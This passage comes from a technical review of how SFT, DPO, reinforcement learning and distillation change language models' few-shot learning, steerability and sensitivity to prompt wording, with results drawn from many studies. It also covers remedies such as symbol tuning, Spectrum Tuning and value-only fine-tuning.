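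RLHF had similar effects. Here, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The model chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. The reward models' scores for the two sides typically differed by 0.08 to 0.5. A gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the trained side by 4.5 at β = 0.2 and by about 3 million at β = 0.02. Multiple-choice steerability fell during training at every β, and fell faster when β was smaller.

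The trained side often became the default even when the preference labels were mixed. At β = 0.001, this happened on 92% of questions when all the labels favoured that side, 93% when three-quarters did and 70% when 55% did.

With DPO, the trained side became the default on nearly every question at every β tested. Steerability depended much more on β, staying above 80% at β = 2 but falling below 25% at β = 0.05. A developer can therefore change a model's default almost completely and keep most of its steerability.

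### Unable or unwilling?

A model might fail to take the opposite side because it can't tell which answer belongs to that side, or because it can tell but doesn't comply. To tell these cases apart, Dierking and colleagues showed the model a principle and the two answers, and asked only which answer matched. If the model got this right for both sides but failed the steering test, they counted the failure as a refusal.

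Few of the failures were refusals. With SFT on Llama-3.1, recognition fell from 76% to 11%, and the model usually failed both tests on the same questions. Dierking and colleagues conclude that recognition failures accompany most of the lost steerability, but they do not claim that these failures cause it.

The recognition test may understate the model's knowledge. The test questions were new, but they offered the same kind of choice as the training, so a model that has learned always to pick the trained side's answer will fail regardless of its knowledge. Even before training, Llama-3.1 passed the steering test on 88% of questions but the recognition test on only 76%, so on at least 12% of questions it could follow both principles but failed to match them to answers. After 1,314 updates, it almost never chose the opposite side's answer, yet on average it still argued for that side in free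 text when told to. A little further training on recognition questions also restored steerability, which would be surprising if the knowledge had been lost.

A second experiment used political survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. SFT toward one group's answers lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

### Why these results don't rank the methods

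DPO was used only on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only on Llama-3.1, so any difference between the two methods could come from the models. The methods also have no common scale for training strength. More updates mean stronger training under any method, but β has no counterpart in SFT, and its effect in RLHF depends on the size of the reward gaps. On GPT-4.1 mini, the learning-rate setting was twice as high for SFT as for DPO.

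The best-matched comparison is between SFT and RLHF on Llama-3.1, which used the same questions, learning rate and number of updates. Averaged over instructions to take one side or the other, free-text steerability ended at 5.85 with SFT and between about 4.3 and 5.5 with RLHF. This is the reverse of what research on forgetting would suggest. Within the RLHF runs, free-text steerability fell with longer training but not with smaller β, and the runs with the smallest β ended among the most steerable.

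However, sampling responses from the model seems to protect earlier abilities, and this form of RLHF does not do it. Dierking and colleagues instead calculated the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly, as sums over two answers from the dataset. The penalty applied only to the balance between those two answers, so it did nothing to stop probability from moving to other text. At β = 0.1, the two answers together ended with only 19% of the model's probability. At the smallest values of β, the judge marked about a third of the free-text responses as malformed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about RLHF as developers normally run it.

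The steering also relied on instructions, which state the principle outright, rather than labelled examples, from which the model must infer it. Sorensen and colleagues tested steering by example, but only on base models and finished tuned ones. A model that ignores an explicit principle would probably ignore a few examples of it too, but the number of examples needed to change a model's answers could still differ between training methods.

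### When worked examples hurt

Reasoning models can do worse with examples even when the examples are correct. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem directly instead.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether better examples would solve this. For each test problem, they retrieved similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two Qwen models distilled from R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one worked example cut accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three cut it by up to 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three.

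The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that only looked similar. In one case, the example used the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and the test problem was about numbers divisible by 22 made from the same digits. The model reused the example's step of splitting the digits into two groups with equal sums, which doesn't follow from the rule for divisibility. In other cases, a model failed to adapt a useful method. One example listed every pair of neighbours to rule out adjacent choices. The test problem ruled out only three chosen chairs in a row, but the model forbade any two adjacent ones.

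The examples did contain useful information. Wang and colleagues had models compare the example with the new problem, write down which ideas carried over, and then solve the problem without the example in view. This method, with an extra round of self-correction, raised the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's AIME score 12 points above its score with no example. Part of that gain may come from the extra computation.

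Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the harm. DeepSeek trained the distilled models by SFT on R1's reasoning, without reinforcement learning, and their accuracy fell too. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly, because it shaped the reasoning they learned to imitate. All five models had learned to reason at length, so the experiment doesn't show how their base versions would have handled the same prompts.

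The total length of the examples is another possible cause. In one test in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random worked examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples were much longer. Using fewer of them, to match the total length of the random ones, brought accuracy back to about 68%.

But length doesn't explain every case. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports that examples also lowered the accuracy of small models that handle images and text. In three of those models, the first example alone caused 86% to 100% of the total drop.

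### Do examples still help the newest models?

Examples can still help a great deal when they define an unfamiliar task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on a puzzle about a hidden map of fruit names. The prompt gives a random walk through the map, and the model has to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The researchers turned reasoning off, or to low for Gemini, and required a one-word answer. The stronger models improved substantially as the number of examples rose from 0 to 32, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy. Shuffling the walk clearly changed the results, so the models were not just eliminating unlikely words.

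On a harder planning task, in which models wrote code for a mathematical solver, *M³P-R1* (2026) found that increasing the number of examples from one to two or four gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash only marginal or inconsistent gains.

Developers' advice varies too. OpenAI's guidance for its o-series reasoning models, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, is to "try zero shot first, then few shot if needed". Google Cloud's *prompting guide* for thinking models suggests that combining several examples with thinking can improve accuracy. Differences in the type of example make the two easier to reconcile. Google's examples are one-line questions and answers that show the desired format, whereas the harmful examples in Wang and colleagues' experiments were long solutions to problems that the models could often solve without them.

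As with other finished models, these results don't separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning.

### Following the prompt over memory

A related test gives the model a passage that contradicts a fact it learned in training. As with reversed labels, the model must override its default answer, but the passage states the new answer directly, so the model does not have to infer a rule.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters in nine ways: five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. They first found 1,089 facts that the model could recall without help, then supplied passages that gave false alternatives. The score is the share of answers that followed the passage, among those that followed either the passage or memory. These are six of the ten results:

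| Training | Training data | Followed the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8% |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | Ordinary questions | 56.9% |
| GRPO, rewarded for the passage's answer | Contradictory passages | 56.6% |
| SFT | Ordinary questions | 58.3% |
| SFT | 78% contradictory passages | 62.0% |
| DPO | Pairs favouring the passage's answer | 64.6% |

Across four runs, DPO gained an average of 9.2 points and the SFT recipe with mostly contradictory passages gained 6.3. On new questions of the kind used in its training, DPO gained 36 to 60 points across five models of up to 7 billion parameters.

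The ranking of the methods largely follows their training data. DPO had 4,500 pairs aimed at this behaviour, while four of the five GRPO versions trained on ordinary questions with rewards that didn't directly target it. The fifth GRPO version is more informative because it did reward the passage's answer and still gained less than a point. But it was run only once, and its data and training budget differed from SFT's.

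GRPO may have had too little to learn from, because all eight sampled responses earned the same reward on 61% of the training prompts, and those prompts therefore had no effect. The researchers tried a short round of SFT first, which made the passage's answer appear in more of the samples, but the share of prompts with identical rewards hardly changed. GRPO then added only 0.1 points. Gupta and Gupta limit their conclusion to the recipes they tested, and cite other 2026 work in which reinforcement learning improved the use of evidence by rewarding it directly.

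The training seems to have strengthened an ability the model already had. The researchers searched each model separately for the eight attention heads with the most influence on this behaviour, and every trained model they examined shared at least seven with the starting model. Adding a vector computed from the starting model's own activations, without any training, reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. The measurements are somewhat rough because the score relies on string matching and agreed only moderately with a language-model judge.

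Preference data can also change which passages a model relies on. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) tested four Llama and OLMo models of 1 to 8 billion parameters after successive training stages. SFT made all four more likely to use passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO then undid this tendency in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but strengthened part of it in an 8-billion-parameter one.

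The two models had trained on different comparisons. In the larger model's data, preferred examples shared more wording with the question than rejected ones did, while in the smaller model's data the difference was slight. Wangsajaya and colleagues therefore attribute DPO's effect to the data, although the models also differed in size. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks mostly preserved whatever pattern DPO had left.

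### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison should start every method from the same base model. Ren and colleagues point out that many studies of SFT and reinforcement learning begin with instruction-tuned models, which makes it hard to separate the new training from the old. The methods should also share the same prompts and human comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons could then score the model's own samples, which allows five versions:

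| Method | Who writes the responses? | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred responses | Fixed dataset | Unused |
| DPO on preferred and rejected responses | Fixed dataset | Made less likely |
| SFT on the highest-scoring samples | Model in training | Unused |
| DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring samples | Model in training | Made less likely |
| PPO or GRPO | Model in training | Made less likely |

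Comparing the two SFT versions would show the effect of on-policy data, and comparing SFT with DPO on the same fixed dataset would show what the rejected responses add. Both can matter a great deal. Hou and colleagues removed SFT's disadvantage on unfamiliar reasoning tasks by changing its data, and Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO improved a model, whereas further SFT on the same preferred responses made it worse.

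Researchers could save many checkpoints from each method and compare models with the same default behaviour, because equal numbers of updates or equal values of β would not make the methods comparable. For instance, they could compare models that choose the trained side on 80% of questions when the prompt gives no guidance. If one method then leaves the model more steerable, the difference can't be due to a smaller change in its default. Repeating this at 60% and 95% would show whether the methods rank the same way as training continues.

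The test should use labelled examples as well as instructions, and vary the number of examples from zero to at least 128. It should include ordinary, reversed and meaningless labels, and measure how many examples each model needs before it follows the new rule. Researchers should report accuracy and loss separately, so that overconfidence isn't mistaken for a failure to learn. For reasoning models, a control prompt with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the effect of the examples from the effect of a longer prompt.

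Each method also needs several runs and a working baseline. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which some reported improvements over ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning came from bugs in the training software. With the bugs fixed, the ordinary sequence did best.

An easier first step would be to run the few-shot tests on the 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints that Karouzos and colleagues used to study variety. This would show where Olmo 3 gained or lost steerability, but not how the methods compare on equal data, because the training stages used very different datasets.

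## How much do answers depend on the wording and choice of examples?

Rewording a prompt or reordering its examples can change a model's accuracy. In recent models the change is typically a few percentage points, but it can be far larger for some models and tasks. SFT often makes small models less sensitive to wording. Few studies have measured how DPO or reinforcement learning affects this sensitivity.

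Researchers vary four features of a prompt:

- Instruction wording, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" or "Classify the sentiment of this review."
- Format, such as "Answer:" or "ANSWER:".
- The order of the examples.
- The selection of examples.

Rewording, reformatting or reordering a prompt should not change the right answer, but a good model should do better when the examples are replaced with more informative ones.

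### Measuring the spread

The usual measure is the standard deviation of accuracy when a model answers the same test questions under several equivalent prompts. Here are two invented models:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 82 |
| 2 | 71 | 75 |
| 3 | 69 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 70 | 58 |
| Mean | 70 | 70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 | 9.2 |

A benchmark that used only prompt 1 would put B 12 points ahead of A, and one that used only prompt 5 would put B 12 points behind. Some studies instead report the gap between the best and worst prompts, which is 2 points for A and 24 for B. That gap tends to grow as researchers try more prompts, so it is comparable only between tests that use the same number of prompts.

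Both measures can miss changes in individual answers. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of statements about who is in front of whom, then asked about two of the people. An equivalent version reworded some statements, for example changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled the list. GPT-5-mini got exactly one of the two versions right on 32.9% of the problems. Its overall scores were still close, at 70.0% on the original version and 72.0% on the rewritten one, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

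Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found something similar in four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the interaction between the wording and the question. A wording that helped with one question often hurt with another, so there was rarely a single best prompt.

### From GPT-3 to newer models

In early few-shot prompting, small changes to the prompt could greatly change accuracy. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts 2021 work in which reordering the examples changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and 2022 work in which a bad order reduced accuracy almost to chance. Formatting could matter as much. Sadrieh cites a gap of up to 76 points between equivalent formats, and one of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

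Newer models usually vary less. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano and 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Scores had an average standard deviation of 1.97 points when only the order changed and 2.25 points when only the set changed. Order therefore mattered almost as much as selection, although most research on prompt design has focused on selection.

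Some of that spread may be noise. If a model's answers to 100 of the 500 test questions were effectively coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 1 point even if no order were better than another. But order had a real effect in some cases. On a task with 14 categories, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% over 128 orders, and scored 63.7% with the order that had done best on a separate set of questions. Good orders did not carry over between tasks; the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another.

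Reasoning before answering can remove much of the sensitivity. On Jiang and Zhai's problems with 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning, 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort. On a separate set of problems with 2,048 people, which were also presented differently, agreement at high effort was only 67.0%.

### When does SFT reduce sensitivity to wording?

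Released chat models tend to be less sensitive to prompt format than their base models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models on prompts that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They split each model's score for the right answer into contributions from groups of words, then measured how much those contributions changed with the format. Almost every chat model was more stable than its base model, and larger models were more stable. Adding examples to the prompt also improved stability, and the first example usually gave most of the benefit.

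Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between chat and base models to SFT, but their sample includes OLMo 2 chat models, which were also trained with DPO and reinforcement learning, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes.

A cleaner test is to measure the same model before and after SFT, which Choi (2026) did in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query, and the training set had 10,000 pairs of queries and passages. Each training run used one fixed instruction, either a short one or a long one that defined relevance in detail. Choi then tested the models with ten other wordings, using their judgements to rank 100 passages for each query. The table gives the standard deviation of the ranking score over those ten wordings, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100:

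| Model | Before SFT | After SFT, short instruction | After SFT, long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

SFT cut the spread in scores across wordings by 54% to 71% in the two smallest models, mainly by improving results under the worst wordings. After training with the short instruction, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.0 to 48.0 under the wording that had been its worst, and from 47.5 to 54.2 under the one that had been its best. A model that has learned the task in training probably relies less on the instruction.

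The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model already had little sensitivity, and neither of its changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two training instructions was more reliable, at 1.03 points (95% interval 0.21 to 1.73), and had the same sign in all three training runs. Training with the long instruction raised the average score, but the score fell slightly, from 70.2 to 69.0, when the test instruction was just "Does the passage answer the query?" plus the two permitted labels. Gemma's difference between the training instructions was in the same direction but not statistically reliable, and Mistral did not show this difference. These results are too limited to establish that short training instructions are generally better.

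Spreads this small can also depend on how researchers score the answers. In a second task, judging product searches, when Qwen3-8B wrote out its answers, its spread rose after SFT from 1.21 points to 1.41 or 1.71, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, the spread went from 1.36 to 1.19 or 1.38. More than 99% of the written answers were valid, so invalid answers don't explain the discrepancy. All five models had already been instruction-tuned and saw no examples in their prompts, so the results are about additional SFT and instruction wording, not few-shot learning.

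SFT with a single template had a similar effect in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), on the narrow task of producing values that follow a stated probability distribution. All 12 fine-tuned models varied less across four versions of the prompt than they had before training.

The same kind of training can hurt performance when a new prompt asks for something different. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models trained with one fixed template could follow changed instructions early in SFT but rapidly lost that ability as training continued. A model that is less sensitive to the instruction will answer more consistently across paraphrases, but it will also be more likely to miss a real change in what the prompt asks for.

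Sadrieh found that training on several wordings raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation on individual questions. Different wordings of the same task pushed 57% of the trainable weights in conflicting directions, and averaging these updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. Resolving the conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation in models where training could change all the weights.

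### Which examples should the training prompts contain?

Developers can also include worked examples in SFT prompts. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends on how closely those examples resemble the question the model is learning to answer. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate English into German, Hindi, Tamil or Lithuanian, with up to five examples in each training prompt. Each language had a general test set and a specialised one, giving 32 combinations of model and test set.

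Models trained with randomly chosen examples had an accuracy that hardly depended on the examples they were given. Even a very close match helped them little, and in that situation they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples. Random examples are seldom relevant to the sentence being translated, so training with them did little to teach the models to use examples.

Training with the most similar examples available had the opposite effect. These models benefited from close matches, but they were generally the weakest of the fine-tuned models when the prompt contained none. They also sometimes copied an irrelevant answer. When one was asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, it gave the translation of an example sentence about the lactose in a tablet.

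Training on a mixture of prompts avoided both problems. Half the prompts had random examples, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had one similar example and several random ones. In about a tenth of the prompts with all random or all similar examples, the researchers also replaced one example with a paraphrase of the training sentence and its correct translation. Models trained this way were among the most accurate whether the test examples were unrelated, loosely related or nearly identical. Tests on database queries and on converting requests into a formal language gave broadly similar results.

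Much of the full recipe's benefit at high similarity comes from the paraphrases. A mixture of random and similar prompts did as well as the full recipe at low and medium similarity but worse at high similarity, and removing the paraphrases from the full recipe made the two equivalent. Some of the closest matches in the test were also paraphrases with the correct translation attached, so a model could do well on them by copying the right example, which the full recipe had given it practice in doing.

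### Stable but wrong

The models trained with random examples were the least sensitive to which examples they saw, because they made so little use of them.

Jiang and Zhai keep stability and correctness apart by sorting pairs of equivalent prompts into three groups. Let R be the share where both answers are right, D the share where both are wrong, and U the share where exactly one is right. Then

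average accuracy = R + U/2

agreement = R + D

For GPT-5-mini, R was 54.6%, D was 12.6% and U was 32.9%, so its average accuracy was about 71% and its agreement about 67%. Agreement rises when a model becomes either consistently right or consistently wrong. When the researchers disabled selected attention heads in Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 81.0% to 93.0% while accuracy on the original prompts fell from 64.5% to 59.0%.

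A bias towards one answer also inflates agreement. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time regardless of the question will give the same answer both times in 82% of pairs by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). R is a better single measure of robustness because it counts only the pairs where the model is right both times.

### What happens after DPO or reinforcement learning?

Few studies test this directly, especially for DPO. Wangsajaya and colleagues compared models after successive training stages, but they varied the features of a supplied passage, not the wording of the instruction or the order of examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks how quirks that SFT introduced into the Tülu 3 models changed during DPO and then reinforcement learning. Some grew stronger and others weaker, with no clear pattern, and they generally persisted.

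There is more evidence on reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check success. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, used PPO to train small, older models to act in text-based environments. Models trained with one prompt format did significantly worse with other formats.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of rewording separately in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. They took models trained with reinforcement learning to do household tasks in a text simulation and paraphrased the instructions, for example changing "put a book in sidetable" to "put a novel in the end table". One 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. Its lead over a 14-billion-parameter model that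 was given a prompt without this training shrank from 13.7 points to 1.7.

Synonyms for objects caused most of the drop in success. The trained 7-billion-parameter models typically succeeded less than 20% of the time with them, although they could still match nearly 80% of the synonyms to the right object when asked directly. They often failed to pick up an object when they came across it under another name. Reinforcement learning may not have made them more fragile overall, since untrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters lost an even larger share of their success rates, which were lower to begin with. Kim and colleagues did not compare them with a model trained with SFT.

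Jiang and Zhai trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They tested it on "in front of" and "behind" after training it on other relations. Agreement between equivalent prompts was 57.3% before training, 56.6% to 58.3% across three versions of SFT, and 73.3% after GRPO. Accuracy on the original prompts rose from 55.6% to 81.2% with GRPO and barely changed with SFT. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the GRPO reward included a bonus for agreement across different presentations of the same problem, and the two methods used different data and training budgets. The GRPO figures also come from the better of two runs, and even that model's agreement was no better than chance on the longest problems.

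Reinforcement learning can also teach a habit that persists however the user words the request. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box, then asked for the answer after four hash signs instead. In four of five training runs, the model became worse at giving the answer in the requested place with all three wordings of the request. The fifth run improved with all three. A test that only compared wordings could easily miss the problem.

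## Which training choices preserve few-shot behaviour?

The best direct evidence supports training on prompts that the model can answer well only by using the examples in them. Symbol tuning and Spectrum Tuning do this, and researchers tested both on new few-shot tasks. Several other remedies reduce forgetting on ordinary benchmarks, but their effect on few-shot behaviour is mostly unknown. Nearly all the evidence comes from supervised training, although mixing pretraining text into PPO restored most of InstructGPT's few-shot scores.

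### Replacing labels with arbitrary symbols

A model can often classify a review from the instruction or the names of the labels, so ordinary instruction tuning does little to make it use the examples in the prompt. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed both cues from 22 classification datasets by dropping the instructions and replacing the labels with random numbers, words or strings of letters.

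They applied this to Flan-PaLM, whose instruction tuning had made it less likely to follow flipped labels. The tests used 11 new datasets, new symbols and four examples of each label. These are the average accuracies before and after symbol tuning:

| Prompt contains | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and familiar labels | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
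| Familiar labels only | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
| Instruction only | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Neither | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The gains were largest with unfamiliar labels. The smallest model got worse when the labels were familiar, and Wei and colleagues suggest that overfitting may have overridden its prior knowledge.

Symbol tuning also helped with flipped labels, which the training had not included. The share of answers that followed the flipped labels rose by 26.5 percentage points in the smallest model and 34.0 in the largest. On average, the models still did little better than guessing. A rise from well below 50% to about 50% means that the models no longer answer by the labels' ordinary meaning, but they could reach 50% without learning the reversed rule. They did learn it on a few datasets, where they scored far above chance.

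The training takes little compute. One to two thousand updates were enough, and a thousand updates took 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

### Spectrum Tuning, step by step

Symbol tuning still uses tasks with one right answer. Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues developed, uses tasks where answers vary, such as survey responses, poems in a given form and draws from a random distribution. Each training step works as follows:

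1. Pick a task, and take its description and a set of examples from one source, such as one person's answers to a survey.
2. Shuffle the examples.
3. Start the sequence with the description 80% of the time, and leave it out otherwise.
4. Add the examples one after another, with an end marker after each output.
5. Compute the ordinary SFT loss on the outputs only, and update the weights. If the description is missing, leave the first output out of the loss too, because nothing has yet told the model what the task is.

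The model makes a single pass through 38,800 such sequences. For the first output, it has only the description, so the loss is lowest when its probabilities match how common each valid answer is. For the tenth, it also has nine earlier answers from the same source, and the loss is lowest when it adjusts its predictions to them by the right amount.

Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the resulting models on tasks from new sources. Across 15 multiple-choice comparisons with the base models, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss in 14 and tied in one. Accuracy rose in three, fell in two and was about the same in ten. On the World Values Survey, the Qwen model predicted 44.3% of people's answers correctly, three to four percentage points more than the base model and the released tuned model.

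Spectrum tuning mainly improves how the models spread their probability. Averaged over the multiple-choice tasks, the released tuned models were 98% as accurate as the Spectrum-tuned ones, but their loss was 2.6 times as high. On the 22 requests with many right answers, the Spectrum-tuned models averaged 36.7 distinct valid answers from a description alone, about three times as many as the released tuned models. Adding three examples raised this average to 49.2, five more than the base models gave.

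Computing the loss on every output in the sequence matters for this result. When the researchers used only the first output, the number of distinct answers from three examples without a description fell from 42.1 to 33.0. When they used only the last output, the number of distinct answers from a description alone fell from 36.7 to 17.1. The type of task matters too. With 3,900 training sequences, tasks that have one right answer led to 21.2 distinct answers from three examples, compared with 35.5 for Spectrum Tuning's own tasks.

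The drawback is that spectrum tuning does not produce a finished assistant. Spectrum-tuned models did about as well as base models on general benchmarks, worse than released tuned models, and they often missed requirements such as "in five words". Developers might instead apply the method to a finished assistant. When Sorensen and colleagues started from the released tuned models in one test, the number of distinct answers given three examples rose from 21.5 to 42.0. Much of the variety lost in post-training therefore seems recoverable, but the test did not check whether the models still followed instructions well.

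### Training with examples for one task

A developer who cares about a single task can fine-tune on few-shot prompts for that task and keep putting examples in the prompt afterwards. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compares this with ordinary fine-tuning and with prompting alone on 23 difficult reasoning tasks. These are the average accuracies for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | 30 labelled examples | About 150 labelled examples |
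|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 57.1 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuning without examples in the prompt | 52.8 | 69.7 |
| Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt | 68.7 | 78.7 |

The combined method was also the best of the three for the 2- and 27-billion-parameter models. It needs a separate training run for each task and a longer prompt for every request. The tests covered only the trained tasks, so they don't show whether the model could still learn a different task from examples.

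### Updating only the value matrix

In each attention head, the query and key matrices determine how much weight a token gives to each token in its context. The value matrix determines what information the head takes from those tokens.

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, show how fine-tuning can damage few-shot learning in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has one attention layer without the usual softmax, which turns scores into weights. Each task is a linear rule, y = θ·x plus noise, with its own coefficients θ. A few-shot prompt gives pairs of x and y, and the model must use them to infer θ and predict y for a new x.

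After pretraining on many random tasks, the model does this well. Without examples it has no information about θ and predicts zero. The developer then fine-tunes it on one task, θ₀, using prompts without examples. For such prompts, the prediction reduces to

(v·x)(q + xᵀQx)

where v comes from the value matrix, and q and Q come from the combined query and key matrices. Q is also what the model uses to compare a new input with the examples. When there are no examples, it only compares the input with itself, which distorts the prediction. If training can change every weight, the best solution is to set Q to zero and make q times v equal θ₀. The model then predicts perfectly without examples but has lost the means of using them.

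Training that can change only the value matrix preserves Q. The next table gives the error above the unavoidable noise with five inputs, scaled so that always predicting zero on θ₀ has an error of 1. The opposite task, −θ₀, reverses the sign of every answer, much as flipped labels do.

| Training | θ₀, no examples | θ₀, many examples | −θ₀, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
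| All attention weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only | 0.222 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Value matrix, with an added few-shot loss | 0.222 | 0 | 0.049 |

The added loss trains the model on few-shot prompts for θ₀. It removes the remaining few-shot error on that task but quadruples the error on the opposite task. Few-shot training on a single task can therefore make a model worse at learning others. This is a good reason to train on many tasks, as symbol tuning and Spectrum Tuning do.

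Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities questions from MMLU. Updating all the weights raised zero-shot accuracy but lowered seven-shot accuracy. Updating only the value matrices raised zero-shot accuracy by a similar amount and preserved few-shot accuracy. Adding a few-shot loss improved few-shot accuracy on humanities questions but reduced it on science and mathematics. Updating fewer weights requires nothing extra, but the result comes from one small model, and examples on MMLU mainly elicit knowledge. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the model could follow examples that contradict its defaults.

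Limiting the update in other ways may not be enough to prevent forgetting. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites work on code in which LoRA caused less forgetting and kept answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. But when Lu used LoRA to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of a company's documents, the model learned less than with full fine-tuning and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

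### Distilling on the model's own responses

On-policy distillation, which several 2026 pipelines use, trains a student model on its own responses with a teacher's guidance on every token. The loss in *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) is the average, over the student's responses, of

Σₜ KL( student(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Both models receive the same partial response, including any mistakes in it, so the student gets feedback on situations it actually reaches. Unlike a single reward for the whole response, the loss indicates which tokens were wrong.

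Lu used this to repair a model. Qwen3-8B scored 85% on the instruction-following test IFEval. Training on a mixture of 70% company documents and 30% chat data lowered the score to 79%. Lu then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on chat prompts, which raised the score to 83% and left the knowledge of the documents intact. By contrast, ordinary SFT lowered Qwen3-32B's IFEval score even though Lu trained it on its own samples. This may be because each small batch differs slightly from the model's own distribution, and the resulting updates accumulate.

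A teacher can restore only behaviour that it has, so a tuned assistant that is hard to steer with examples would pass on that weakness. A developer could instead use the base model as the teacher on few-shot prompts, but Lu's experiments tested only chat prompts and a tuned teacher.

Self-distillation does without a second model. In the version from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the teacher is the same model with a demonstration c added to its prompt, and the student sees only the question x. The loss is

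KL( π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) )

so the student learns to answer as it would have if it had seen the demonstration. In practice, the reverse order of KL worked best at each token, and the teacher's weights were a moving average of the student's.

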